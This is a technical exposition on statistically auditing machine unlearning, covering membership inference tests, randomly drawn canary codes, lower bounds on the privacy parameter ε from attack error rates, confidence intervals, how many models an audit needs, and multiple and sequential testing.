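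The first three premises apply to an unlearning audit if "trained without the data" means retrained on the retain set. The fourth often doesn't, because the provider has the data and the code and can retrain a small classifier many times. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference as sound when the people running the test control the training. Retrained models also account for the lookalikes and the fan sites, because both stay in the retain set and affect the reference models in the same way as the audited model.

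For a large language model, the answer depends on when the data entered training. If it was added during fine-tuning, the provider can repeat just that stage, as Hayes and colleagues did 20 times with PaLM 2. If the publisher's manuscript was in the original training text, retraining is usually infeasible and the fourth premise holds almost entirely. The premise also holds if the provider refuses to cooperate, or if the auditor cannot check that the models the provider supplies were retrained.

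Both sides of an unlearning audit agree that the original model was trained on the data, whereas an outsider in a copyright case would first have to prove it. This agreement helps the auditor check that her test can detect the data at all, but it doesn't give her the test's false accusation rate.

### A canary drawn at random

Zhang and colleagues' main remedy avoids retraining by randomizing the data instead of the model. Suppose that before handing over the manuscript, the publisher picks one of 1,000 meaningless reference codes at random and hides it in the text. After the deletion, the auditor computes the model's loss on all 1,000 codes and rejects the claim of forgetting if the planted code's loss is among the ten lowest.

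Call the set of codes X, its size |X|, and the number of top ranks that lead to an accusation k. Take any one model that was trained without the planted code. Its ranking of the codes is fixed, and at most k of them can be in the top k places. Because the publisher drew the code at random and the draw had no effect on the model, the chance that she drew one of those is at most k/|X|. This holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over all of them:

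false accusation rate ≤ k ÷ |X|

With ten places and 1,000 codes, the bound is 1%. The auditor doesn't need to know anything about the training data or procedure, or to estimate a hit rate as with Athena's triggers. A model that is unusually biased toward one code can cause a false accusation only if the publisher happened to draw that code, and the bound already includes that risk.

The proof has two conditions. The draw must be uniform, which rules out picking a code because it looks nice. The code must also have no influence on the rest of the training data, so it should be one that no reader would notice or quote. The publisher's original 20 questions don't meet the first condition, because a real sentence may read better than its altered copy. She could have fixed this by choosing at random between two versions of each sentence, as Huang and colleagues do with their marked records.

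Approximate unlearning complicates the second condition because the unlearned model starts from weights that the code influenced. If the method is (ε, δ)-certified, the definition gives a weaker bound of e^ε × k/|X| + δ. At ε = 1 and a tiny δ, the 1% becomes 2.7%. Solving the same inequality for ε gives an estimate of ε from a successful test. Without a certificate, the 1% bound still applies to providers that retrained, but an honest provider using an approximate method might fail more often.

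Unlearning can also push the code to the bottom of the ranking. The auditor can catch this by rejecting if the code is in the top five or the bottom five, which keeps the bound at 1%.

The bound doesn't limit the rate of false certification, so the auditor also has to rank the codes in the original model. If the planted code ranked 400th before the deletion, a rank of 430th afterwards is no evidence that the deletion worked. If it ranked first, the fall to 430th shows that the model has lost most of its preference for the code, though the model may still retain other traces of the manuscript.

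A publisher who planted nothing can also try to make the model recite the text. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false accusation rate for this test as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. For a 50-word passage, there are so many plausible continuations that a false accusation is very unlikely, unless the retain set quotes the same passage. Failing to extract the text is again only weak evidence that the model has forgotten it.

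### Are the errors unavoidable?

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, make a more general objection to audits by membership inference. An ordinary attack learns to tell training data from unseen data, and the auditor then applies it to a third kind, data that the model has unlearned. Sun and colleagues say they prove that this mismatch makes errors unavoidable and the audits too optimistic. The proof gives this bound:

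error on unlearned data ≤ error on the attack's own training data + sampling error + √(D ÷ 2)

D measures how far the attack's training data differs from the unlearned data. Because the proof gives only an upper bound on the error, the error could be larger when the two differ but doesn't have to be, and the bound doesn't show its direction. If unlearning works perfectly, the forgotten data looks like unseen data and the attack may classify it correctly. The proof therefore doesn't justify the word "unavoidable".

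The practical worry is still justified, as the overshooting model in the first table shows. U-LiRA and RULI already address much of it by training shadow models and applying unlearning to them, which takes a lot of computing time.

Sun and colleagues' alternative, *statistical membership inference* (SMI), needs no shadow models. The auditor extracts the model's internal features for three groups: retained data, never-trained data and the forget set. She then treats the forget set as a blend of the other two and estimates ρ, the share that looks never-trained:

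forget set ≈ (1 − ρ) × retained data + ρ × never-trained data

For a single score, matching the averages gives ρ = (retained − forgotten) ÷ (retained − never-trained). If retained photographs average 5, never-trained ones 2 and forgotten ones 2.6, ρ is 2.4 ÷ 3, or 80%. SMI itself matches how the features vary together, and a variant, SMI-M, uses MMD, the distance between groups introduced earlier.

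The researchers tested SMI-M on fully retrained models, which should score 100%. In the main results they scored 90% to 94%, generally closer to 100% than with the membership inference attacks used for comparison. Part of the shortfall probably arises because ρ is capped at 100%, so random errors can only lower it. Among approximate methods, fine-tuning scored 55% to 69%, and SCRUB, one of the two best methods in Hayes and colleagues' tests, scored 62% to 78%. The gap between these scores and those of retrained models is wide enough to be useful, but an auditor who demanded 95% would falsely accuse every provider that retrained. She has to set the threshold from retrained models, or at least from data the model is known never to have seen.

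A high ρ is also ambiguous, since 80% could mean that every record is mostly forgotten, or that 80% of the people are safe and the other 20% are as exposed as before. Overshooting is a problem here too, because the cap hides it. If the forgotten photographs averaged −1, the simple formula would give 200%, which the cap would turn into a perfect score. Sun and colleagues report that when they faked unlearning with adversarially altered images, the estimate came out far above 10, or 1,000%. They treat such a value as a warning sign, but the auditor would have to remove the cap to see it. She should also check how well the blend fits the forget set, because ρ has no clear meaning if the fit is poor.

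SMI-M's main advantage is speed. One audit took about four seconds, while training a single shadow model took 41 minutes. But the auditor needs access to the model's internal features and at least 20 forgotten examples per class. For someone who wants a single photograph removed, LiRA and its unlearning versions are still better if someone is willing to train the shadow models.

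## Turning test errors into a lower bound on ε

A certificate with a small ε limits how well any attack can tell unlearned models from models that never saw the forget set. So if an attack does tell them apart, its error rates give a lower bound on ε. An auditor can compare that bound with the ε a provider claims, or use it to rank methods that have no certificate.

### Solving the inequalities for ε

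A false alarm is again a retrained model that the attack labels as unlearned, and a missed detection is an unlearned model that it labels as retrained. Solving the two inequalities of certified unlearning for ε gives

ε ≥ ln[(1 − δ − missed detection) ÷ false alarm]

ε ≥ ln[(1 − δ − false alarm) ÷ missed detection]

Both inequalities have to hold, so ε is at least the larger of the two values. Suppose an attack flags 40% of the unlearned models and 5% of the retrained ones, and δ is negligible. The first line gives ln(0.40 ÷ 0.05) = 2.08 and the second gives ln(0.95 ÷ 0.60) = 0.46. If those error rates are exact, the algorithm's ε is at least 2.08.

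An auditor can also fix ε and solve for δ. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), which is about differentially private training, counts a lower bound on either parameter as evidence of a violation if it exceeds the claimed value. The bound on δ is more informative about rare but total failures. In the earlier example, the algorithm retrains 95% of the time and returns the original model the other 5%. An attack that recognises the original model without false alarms gives an infinite ε, whereas solving for δ gives 5%, the algorithm's actual failure rate.

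### How the 2023 competition estimated ε

Triantafillou and colleagues used these formulas to score the entries in their competition on photographs of faces:

1. Train 512 models on the retain set with different random seeds, and run the entrant's unlearning algorithm 512 times.
2. Take one photograph from the forget set and record each model's scaled confidence in the right age group, using the same scaling as LiRA. This gives 1,024 numbers.
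3. Try many rules for separating the two groups of numbers. Some rules use one threshold. Others use two, and assign everything between them to the group with the sharper peak.
4. Compute ε from each rule's error rates and keep the largest value, which comes from the strongest attack.
5. Do the same for every photograph in the forget set, convert each ε to points, and average the points.

Two-threshold rules matter because some unlearning algorithms produce confidences with the same centre as those of retrained models but less spread, and a single threshold separates the two distributions poorly.

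A photograph with an ε below 0.5 gets the maximum score, and the score halves with each further 0.5, so an ε of 2.08 gets a sixteenth of the maximum. The organisers then multiplied the average score by two ratios of the unlearned models' accuracy to the retrained models', one for the retain set and one for new photographs, so an entrant couldn't win by destroying the model's accuracy.

Triantafillou and colleagues considered scoring each algorithm by the photograph with the highest ε, but many algorithms get similar scores that way. Averaging over photographs makes sense for ranking entries, but it is less suitable for an audit on behalf of one person, because a single photograph can have a very high ε even when the average is good.

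The number of models also limits how large a finite estimate of ε can be. The procedure discards any rule that has exactly one error rate of zero, on the grounds that more models would probably have produced an error, and sets ε to infinity if both are zero. The largest finite estimate from N models of each kind is therefore ln(N − 1), or 6.2 for 512. In their later analysis, Triantafillou and colleagues found some photographs with estimates near a maximum of about 6 for every algorithm, so the true ε for those photographs could be far higher.

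### The bias from keeping the best attack

The procedure picks the best rule and measures its errors on the same models, so it favors rules that fit those models by luck. This can greatly inflate the estimate of ε for a single photograph. Suppose the unlearning is perfect, so all 1,024 numbers come from one distribution and the true ε is 0. If the threshold is just above the second-highest number in one group, exactly one member of that group exceeds it. With probability 5/16, or about 31%, the other group holds at least three of the top four places, so at least three of its members exceed the threshold and the estimate is at least ln 3, or about 1.1.

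The same can happen at the low end. With a fine enough sweep, a perfect algorithm would therefore get an ε of 1.1 or more on about 53% of photographs, and would get at most a quarter of the marks on each of them.

The remedy is to choose the rule on some models and measure its errors on others. When Triantafillou and colleagues did this with 1,024 models of each kind for each step, the forgetting scores rose slightly, as expected, and the ranking of the algorithms stayed the same. The bias therefore matters little in a competition, but it matters more to an auditor comparing an estimate with a provider's claimed ε, because it could lead her to accuse a provider whose algorithm is perfect.

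The competition's estimate can also be too low, because the rules use only one number per model and an attack that used more information might separate the groups better. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on ε.

### What the estimate costs

The competition needed 512 retrained models but only one original model, because the organisers ran each algorithm 512 times from the same original. That saved a lot of computation but penalised one of the leading entries. Its algorithm added no explicit noise, so runs from one original model probably covered too little of the variation among retrained models.

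For their later analysis, the researchers repeated the whole estimate 20 times, each time with 1,024 fresh original models and 1,024 fresh retrained ones, for a total of 20,480 of each. Training only 1,024 of each and reusing them in all 20 repetitions gave similar scores and the same ranking.

Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation that takes far more compute than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning. A developer could justify the compute by relying on one evaluation for many later deletions, but only with good evidence that the algorithm performs as well on new forget sets as on the one tested.

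### From an estimate to a confidence bound

Even with a rule fixed in advance, an estimate from a limited number of models can be badly wrong. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) gives an extreme example in which an attack correctly flags one of N models and labels the rest negative. The false alarm rate is zero, so the estimated ε is infinite as long as 1/N exceeds δ. Two more trials could add one false alarm and one missed detection, and the estimate would fall to zero.

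Auditors therefore replace each observed error rate with an upper confidence limit, usually by the *Clopper-Pearson* method. After x errors in N trials, this limit is the error rate at which the probability of x or fewer errors is 2.5%. Each limit is too low at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold at least 95% of the time. Putting the two limits into the formulas gives a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

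The table applies this to the attack that flags 40% of unlearned models and 5% of retrained ones. The estimate of ε is 2.08 in every row.

| Models of each kind | 95% lower bound on ε | Highest possible bound, if the attack makes no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 7.9 |

The last column shows a ceiling that applies however badly the algorithm leaks. If the attack makes no errors in N trials, the upper limit p on its error rate satisfies (1 − p)^N = 0.025, so p is about 3.7/N. With a tiny δ, the bound can't exceed roughly

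ln(N ÷ 3.7)

Published results fit this formula. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) reports a ceiling of 4.54 for 500 trials at 99% confidence, where 5.3 replaces 3.7 in the formula. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested simple convex models with 200,000 test points, about 100,000 for each hypothesis, and their bounds levelled off near 10.19, compared with 10.2 from the formula.

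At the other extreme, Sarmasarkar and colleagues report that a test with ten runs gives a bound of zero even if it makes no errors. That is consistent with five runs for each hypothesis, where the upper limit on each error rate is 52%. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) points out that the bound is zero when the two limits and δ add up to 1 or more. A test that makes no errors needs at least six runs for each hypothesis to give a positive bound.

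The ceiling grows with the logarithm of N, so doubling the number of models raises it by only 0.7. To refute a claimed ε of 10, an auditor would need more than 80,000 models of each kind and an attack that never failed. The competition's 512 models could support a bound of at most 4.9 at 95% confidence, too low to establish its estimates near 6.

She can still try several thresholds if she corrects for how many she tries. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) uses separate calibration runs to pick K thresholds, then computes each Clopper-Pearson limit at level 5% ÷ 2K, so that all the limits hold at once with 95% confidence. With 20 thresholds and 512 models of each kind, this correction lowers the ceiling from 4.9 to 4.3.

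Other intervals use the data more efficiently. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) notes that Clopper-Pearson often needs thousands or millions of observations for high confidence. It describes a Bayesian method that gives much tighter bounds, and another interval that bounds the ratio of the two rates directly. But the Bayesian interval depends on a prior for the error rates, so it doesn't give the same guarantee against false accusation as Clopper-Pearson.

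### Thousands of guesses about one model

Sarmasarkar and colleagues get more evidence from each run by making many guesses about the same model. Their auditor controls the training data and proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the candidate forget data into m batches, which may be single images.
2. Pick half of the batches at random and train a model on them together with the retain set. Then unlearn the chosen batches. The other half never enter this run.
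3. Score each batch by how strongly the unlearned model suggests that it was in the training data. The scores are likelihood ratios in the style of LiRA, fitted on separate calibration runs.
4. Guess "included" for the r/2 batches with the highest scores and "left out" for the r/2 with the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
5. Repeat with a new random choice, and average the number of right guesses over the runs.

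If unlearning is perfect, about half of the guesses will be right. Abstaining on some batches can raise the lower bound on ε, but abstaining on too many leaves too little evidence. As the number of guesses r grows, the auditor has to include batches about which the model provides little information, and the bound eventually falls.

To turn right guesses into a bound, Sarmasarkar and colleagues start from the 2ε limit, described earlier, on how far two unlearned models with different forget sets can differ. The process that leads from the random choice to the guesses then satisfies *local differential privacy* with parameter 2ε, a standard designed for people who randomise their own answers before handing them over. If there are M equally likely choices of batches, the guesses can't make any one of them more probable than

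e^(2ε) ÷ (e^(2ε) + M − 1)

Multiplying this by the number of choices that would make a given number of guesses right gives an upper limit on how often the auditor can get that many right. She finds the largest 2ε that her results rule out at the 5% level and halves it to get a lower bound on ε. The bound is valid even if the likelihood ratios rest on a poor statistical model, because a poor model only makes the guesses worse.

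The researchers audited four methods without valid certificates on a small image classifier and a small language model. For the classifier, they used 4,500 of the 45,000 CIFAR-100 training images as candidates and made 3,000 guesses per run, each about a single image. They drew the candidates at random in the *uniform* split and from largely different classes than the retain set in the *adversarial* split. The language model learned to predict the text of Shakespeare's plays character by character. For this model, they divided the lines of 33 roles into 400 chunks and made 100 guesses per run.

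| Method | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, adversarial | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based (uses the curvature of the error) | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning with frequent ascent steps | about 100 | 0 | 13.2 |

An ε of 142.5 looks absurd, since e^142.5 is about 10^62, but the auditor didn't identify every image. When there are many batches and the score is far from perfect, the formula works out at roughly

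(r ÷ 2) × [ln 2 + a × ln a + (1 − a) × ln(1 − a)]

where a is the share of right guesses. For 3,000 guesses, 142.5 corresponds to being right about 71% of the time. An auditor who judged one image at a time with that accuracy would get an ε of only about 0.9. The figure is so large because the definition covers the whole forget set at once, and 3,000 modest leaks add up.

Bounds from audits with different numbers of guesses therefore aren't comparable. Fine-tuning scored 16.1 on Shakespeare with 100 guesses, which corresponds to getting about 88% of them right. Each guess was more reliable there than in the CIFAR-100 audit that gave 142.5.

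The Hessian-based result is the most useful for an auditor. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, the method's certificate covers only convex training losses, so it doesn't hold for a neural network, and the audit would expose a provider that quoted it anyway. Using ten times as much noise lowered the bound to 0.2, but accuracy on new images fell from 51% to 19%.

In the bottom row, the score depends heavily on the forget set. The same algorithm scored about 100 when the forgotten images resembled the retained ones and 0 when they didn't. The uniform result alone is enough to refute a certificate, but an auditor who tried only the adversarial split would have found nothing wrong.

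Each run took 45 minutes to an hour on one graphics card. These audits needed 50 calibration runs and ten evaluation runs per setting, far fewer than the competition's 512 retrainings.

### What a bound of zero shows

The certified methods did much better. For the noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues, which Sarmasarkar and colleagues call model clipping, the lower bound on ε was about 0 at every setting, including one with a nominal ε of 100,000. Sarmasarkar and colleagues correctly describe this as consistent with the certificate, but any other result would also have been consistent with it.

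The audit of certified methods used only six batches of 750 images, because noise hides the effect of smaller batches. There are 20 ways to choose three batches out of six. Even if the auditor guessed all six correctly in all 100 runs, the lower bound on ε would be about 3.2. The audit therefore had no power to reject a claimed ε of 10, let alone 100,000.

The audit had a little power against a claim of 1. To reject that claim, the auditor would need to get an average of 5.4 of the six batches right, or 90%. A method that used the full allowance of ε = 1 would let her get about 64% right, which the formula would convert to a bound of only 0.1. A provider's true ε could therefore be well above a claimed 1 and still pass.

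The zero does show that the guesses were hardly better than chance. Either the noise hides the forgotten batches or a better attack would find them, and the audit can't distinguish these cases. The bounds were also small for the other certified method, rewind-to-delete, but the model's accuracy was only around 4%, so it had learned little about its training data that an attack could detect.

To find out how much of the gap comes from weak auditing, Sarmasarkar and colleagues studied convex problems, where they could work out the mechanism exactly. At a nominal ε of 100, the lower bound was 2.3 for one method and reached the ceiling of 10.2 for another. Part of the gap comes from conservative proofs. In a one-parameter problem tuned to bring out the worst case, the unlearned and retrained weights were only about a fifth as far apart as the proof allowed. In a logistic regression, the ratio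 was about 3 in 100,000, and the lower bound was zero. Methods like these add enough noise to cover the proof's worst case, so in practice they can leak much less than their nominal ε suggests.

Every attack gives a lower bound on ε, and a better attack can only raise that bound. One attack with few enough errors can therefore refute a claimed upper bound on ε. *Debugging Differential Privacy* used such a lower bound to show that an algorithm with a published privacy proof was flawed. But to establish that ε is at most 1, an auditor would have to rule out every possible attack on every possible forget set, which takes a proof rather than an experiment. The 95% confidence level accounts for sampling error but not for attacks she didn't try.

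Such an audit limits only the chance of a false accusation, so an auditor who publishes a lower bound of zero should also publish the ceiling. Readers can then see which claims the audit could have refuted.

### Certificates with δ above zero

Sarmasarkar and colleagues' main test assumes δ = 0, but the certified methods they audited have δ > 0. Gaussian noise usually requires a positive δ because very rare outcomes can be far more likely under one procedure than under the other. Strictly, a large bound from this test therefore refutes only a promise with δ = 0, which these providers did not make.

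The researchers extended their formula to positive δ, but the extended version multiplies δ by the number of possible sets of guesses. With 4,500 batches, that number is around e^4475, so even δ = 10^−10 makes the bound useless.

A more direct argument seems to avoid the problem. The reference model doesn't depend on which batches the auditor picked, so guesses based on it can be right only by luck. The definition of certified unlearning then gives

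P(at least v right guesses) ≤ e^ε × P(at least v right guesses by luck) + δ

The same reasoning worked for the publisher's randomly drawn reference code. The probability of getting 71% of 3,000 guesses right by luck is below 10^−120. If the Hessian-based method had a valid certificate with ε = 200 and δ = 0.00001, about one run in 100,000 would reach that score. For ten runs to average 71%, at least one has to reach it, and the probability of that is about 1 in 10,000. So the CIFAR-100 result does contradict any such certificate. The argument also makes the halving unnecessary, and dropping it would roughly double the largest bounds in the table.

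### An audit that fine-tuning passes

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, tested ten unlearning methods on six datasets with an audit inspired by "proof of ignorance", the idea of showing that one does not know something. The audit doesn't require retrained models, a large collection of shadow models or interference with the original training. Hessian-based methods failed it even when they had a formal certificate, which agrees with Sarmasarkar and colleagues. But methods based on fine-tuning could pass, which contrasts with the bounds of 81.5 and 84 for fine-tuning on CIFAR-100.

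The two audits test different hypotheses. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' null is that the algorithm's outputs stay within a stated ε of a reference that never saw the data, whichever records are to be forgotten. Their auditor chooses the training data, repeats the training, and combines weak signals from thousands of images. The 81.5 for fine-tuning corresponds to about 66% correct guesses. Ye and colleagues test whether a given model still reveals information about the designated data. A model that leaks only a little information about each image could reasonably pass their test even if the algorithm that produced it fails Sarmasarkar and colleagues' test.

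Ye and colleagues also report that fine-tuning can succeed "even when the target data remain in the original dataset". This suggests that their criterion concerns what the model reveals, not how the provider produced it. A provider that claims its model is equivalent to a retrained one needs to pass the stricter test, and other evidence suggests that fine-tuning does poorly on it. Fine-tuning had the lowest forgetting score of the methods that Triantafillou and colleagues compared, and several photographs had an ε near the top of the scale.

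Ye and colleagues' audit is much easier to run because it needs no retrained models, but it doesn't show what score a model that had really forgotten would get. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), an audit of fine-tuned language models, used exact retraining to measure that score and found that one of its own membership comparisons had been misaligned. Against the retrained reference, no approximate method it tested met all three criteria in the same configuration: removing the membership signal, changing the model specifically on the deleted data, and keeping the model useful. It concludes that a score near chance isn't evidence of forgetting "until the reference establishes what chance means".

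## How many queries and models a verdict needs

Suppose an auditor asks one unlearned model a thousand questions and finds no trace of the forget set. She has good evidence about that model, but she has seen only one run of the provider's algorithm. If the algorithm fails in 30% of runs, there is a 70% chance that the model she tests will look clean, however many questions she asks.

### What counts as one observation

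Each observation is one random draw, and the claim an auditor can support depends on what she draws. If she picks 1,000 questions at random from a large pool, she can use the answers to estimate how the model would do on the whole pool. For a claim about the algorithm, each draw is a fresh training run followed by unlearning. One model is enough for a publisher who cares only about the model that customers use, but a regulator approving a deletion process that will run thousands of times needs many models.

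Unlearning researchers often train one model and run the unlearning algorithm on it three, five or ten times. Lanyon and colleagues tested this practice in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*. They trained image classifiers with 75 random seeds and unlearned each one ten times. Let I be the number of trained models, J the number of unlearning runs per model, and r the share of the variance in results that comes from training. Then r is also the correlation between two runs that start from the same model, and

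variance of the average = (total variance ÷ I) × [r + (1 − r) ÷ J]

This is the variance that a smaller number of fully independent runs would give:

effective sample size = I × J ÷ [1 + (J − 1) × r]

For UNSIR, a method that damages the model with artificial noise and then repairs it, r averaged 0.52 for accuracy on the forgotten class. Ten runs from one trained model therefore provide as much information as 1.8 independent runs, and a million would provide as much as 1.9.

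After Lanyon and colleagues corrected a fault in the published code for selective synaptic dampening, the method always gave the same result from the same starting model, so extra unlearning runs on that model add no information. Across training seeds, however, the unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Estimating the average to within 1 point either way, at 95% confidence, would take about 1,750 trained models. For training with random labels, one model was enough because the results hardly varied.

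If training costs much more than unlearning, some repetition still pays. The best number of unlearning runs per trained model is

√[(1 − r) ÷ r × cost of training ÷ cost of unlearning]

If r = 0.5 and training takes 100 times as much compute, the result is ten runs. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU took about ten minutes, so an auditor has time to train with several seeds when the data entered during fine-tuning.

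Questions can also be correlated, like the 20 about each author in TOFU. If answers about the same author had a correlation of 0.2, the 400 questions in the largest forget set would be equivalent to about 83 independent ones, and the gap in truth ratios needed for a p-value of 5% would rise from 0.10 to about 0.21.

### How the number grows

Take two fully specified hypotheses, such as "the model guesses" and "the model is right 80% of the time". Each observation changes the likelihood ratio between them. Let D be the average increase in the logarithm of that ratio per observation when the second hypothesis is true. This is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the two hypotheses. After n independent observations the logarithm has grown by about n × D. For an error rate of 5% the ratio has to reach roughly 20, and in general

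n ≈ ln(1 ÷ error rate) ÷ D

There is also a strict lower limit. Reducing all the evidence to one verdict can't increase the divergence between the hypotheses. With a false-alarm rate α and a missed-detection rate β, the test therefore needs

n × D ≥ (1 − β) × ln[(1 − β) ÷ α] + β × ln[β ÷ (1 − α)]

The right-hand side is 2.65 when both error rates are 5%, 4.50 when both are 1%, and 6.89 when both are 0.1%. Cutting both error rates from 5% to 0.1% therefore takes only about 2.6 times as many observations.

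Fainter traces take many more questions to detect. In the publisher's quiz, D is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or 0.193, so she needs at least 14 questions to get both error rates down to 5%. The smallest test that does this has 28 questions and refuses at 19 or more right answers. If the model is right only 60% of the time, the trace is a third as strong and D falls to 0.020. The lower bound rises to 132 questions, and a real test takes about 270, nearly ten times as many as before.

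The limit shows roughly how many observations a test needs, though a real test may need about twice as many. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) gives a formula for this number, based on related divergences, that is correct to within a constant factor even when the two error rates differ.

### The 530 models behind a small ε

Certified unlearning with δ = 0 limits D directly, because it caps the likelihood ratio at e^ε. One model reveals most if the algorithm leaves a visible mark on a share e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε) of unlearned models and the mark appears on 1 ÷ (1 + e^ε) of reference models. Seeing the mark adds ε to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and not seeing it subtracts ε. On average,

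D = ε × (e^ε − 1) ÷ (e^ε + 1) = ε × tanh(ε ÷ 2)

No algorithm with that ε can exceed this maximum. *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Nuradha, George and Hirche, 2026) proves a more general bound for differential privacy, which has the same maximum when δ = 0.

At ε = 0.1, D is at most 0.0050, so distinguishing the unlearning algorithm from retraining with both error rates at 5% takes at least 2.65 ÷ 0.0050, or about 530, independent models. At ε = 1, D can be as high as 0.46, which lowers the minimum to six models.

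| ε | Greatest D per model | Models needed, at least | Models needed if the algorithm leaves the most visible mark allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | about 530 | about 1,080 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 22 | about 45 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 2 | 3 |

For small ε, the minimum number of models is about 5.3 ÷ ε², so halving ε quadruples it. At ε = 0.1 the minimum is about 530 models, which would take about three weeks on one graphics card if each took an hour. An auditor who has tested only 50 models and found no difference from retraining can't rule out ε = 0.1.

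These figures understate the auditor's work because they assume she already knows how both kinds of model behave. In practice, she has to train more models to find out. An algorithm that leaks less than its certificate permits is even harder to detect. The limit no longer holds when δ is above zero, because one very rare outcome might identify the algorithm with certainty.

### When every trial comes out clean

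Some algorithms usually work and occasionally fail badly. An auditor may then want to know the *leak rate*, the share of runs that leave a trace. If the leak rate is p, the probability that n independent runs all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, she needs

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

To show with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 1%, an auditor needs 299 runs with no leaks. To show that it is below 0.1%, she needs 2,995. Both numbers are roughly 3 divided by the rate she wants to rule out. If she allows one leak, she needs 473 runs for the 1% threshold instead of 299.

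This assumes that her test catches every leak. If it catches only 80% of them, she needs 373 clean results instead of 299. With an attack that catches 8.4% of leaks, as LiRA did with training images on CIFAR-10, she needs 3,565.

False alarms can also make a perfect algorithm fail. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per run, a perfect algorithm would pass all 299 runs in about two of every ten million audits. To give it a 95% chance of passing, the auditor would need a false-alarm rate below about one in 5,800. LiRA's 8.4% detection rate was measured at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, at which a perfect algorithm would pass all 3,565 runs less than 3% of the time. The rule is therefore practical mainly for tests that rarely raise false alarms, such as trying to make the model recite a long passage.

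The same rule applies to records. If an auditor draws 299 deletion requests at random and finds no trace of any of them in one model, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the requests left a trace she could have detected. This result applies only to the model she tested, so she would have to test the next one separately.

### Many tests at once

If the tests are independent, an auditor who tests 20 honest providers at the 5% level has a 64% chance of accusing at least one (1 − 0.95^20). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so each provider is tested at the 0.25% level. The chance of any false accusation is then at most 5%, even if the tests are correlated.

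Holm's correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The auditor sorts the K p-values and compares the smallest with α ÷ K, the next with α ÷ (K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose α is 0.05 and four providers have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020 and 0.300. With Bonferroni's correction, the auditor compares all four with 0.0125 and rejects two claims. With Holm's, the third threshold is 0.025, so the auditor rejects three.

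Under either correction, the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of K ÷ α. For a 95% chance of catching a provider that kept the data, testing 20 providers instead of one roughly doubles the observations needed for each. A regulator screening thousands of models might prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of accusations that are false rather than the chance of making any false accusation.

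If the null is that the model has not forgotten, a multiple-testing correction guards against false certification. If a provider tries 20 unlearning settings and submits whichever passes, the auditor should correct for all 20 tests. The auditor needs no correction when the provider has to pass every test, as with the two one-sided tests in TOST.

### A test that could not reject anything

With a rank test, the correction can make rejection impossible. The screen in Yang and Yeung's *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* had this problem. It ranks m forgotten facts among n never-learned ones by how improbable they are under the model.

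They proved a lower limit on the number of facts such a test needs:

1. If the model treats both kinds of fact alike, every way of assigning m of the m + n ranks to the forgotten facts is equally likely. There are C(m+n, m) ways.
2. The strongest possible evidence of retention is that the forgotten facts take the m lowest ranks. Only one of the assignments does this, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ C(m+n, m).
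3. With K candidates, Holm's correction rejects nothing unless the smallest p-value is at most α ÷ K.
4. The test can therefore exclude a candidate only if

C(m+n, m) ≥ K ÷ α

The bound doesn't depend on the data. A candidate that remembers every forgotten fact perfectly still passes if the numbers are too small.

Yang and Yeung had 16 or 20 candidates in each group, so at α = 5% they needed at least 320 or 400 assignments. Four forgotten and four never-learned facts give only 70, too few for the screen to exclude any of the 820 candidates. From that result alone, a reader might have concluded that unlearning had succeeded for all of them. With 16 never-learned facts there are 4,845 assignments, and the screen excluded 498 candidates. Of those 498, 238 had the smallest p-value the test can produce.

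The auditor can add never-learned facts just by querying the model about them, whereas adding forgotten facts changes what the model was trained on. With four forgotten facts, eight never-learned ones would have been enough to meet the bound in every group. Meeting the bound makes a rejection possible, but the test may still have low power against a faint trace.

The bound also applies to a request to remove a single record. With m = 1 there are n + 1 assignments, so at the 5% level the auditor needs at least 19 comparable records that the model never saw. If she tests 20 candidate models, she needs at least 399 such records.

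### Stopping early

All these calculations require the auditor to guess the strength of the trace before she starts. If she guesses too high, the test will be inconclusive, and if she guesses too low, she collects more observations than she needs. If she instead checks the p-value after each observation and stops once it falls below 5%, her false-positive rate can rise above 5%.

That inflates the error rate. In *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 analysts who did this on data where the null was true. After 200 observations, about 24% had wrongly rejected it, and all of them would eventually do so if they continued indefinitely.

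An *e-value* avoids the problem. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines it as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null is true. An auditor can read it as the payoff of a one-pound bet against the null, at odds that are fair or worse for her if the null is true. She starts with one pound, bets it on the first observation, bets the proceeds on the second, and so on, and rejects the null if she ever has at least 20 pounds.

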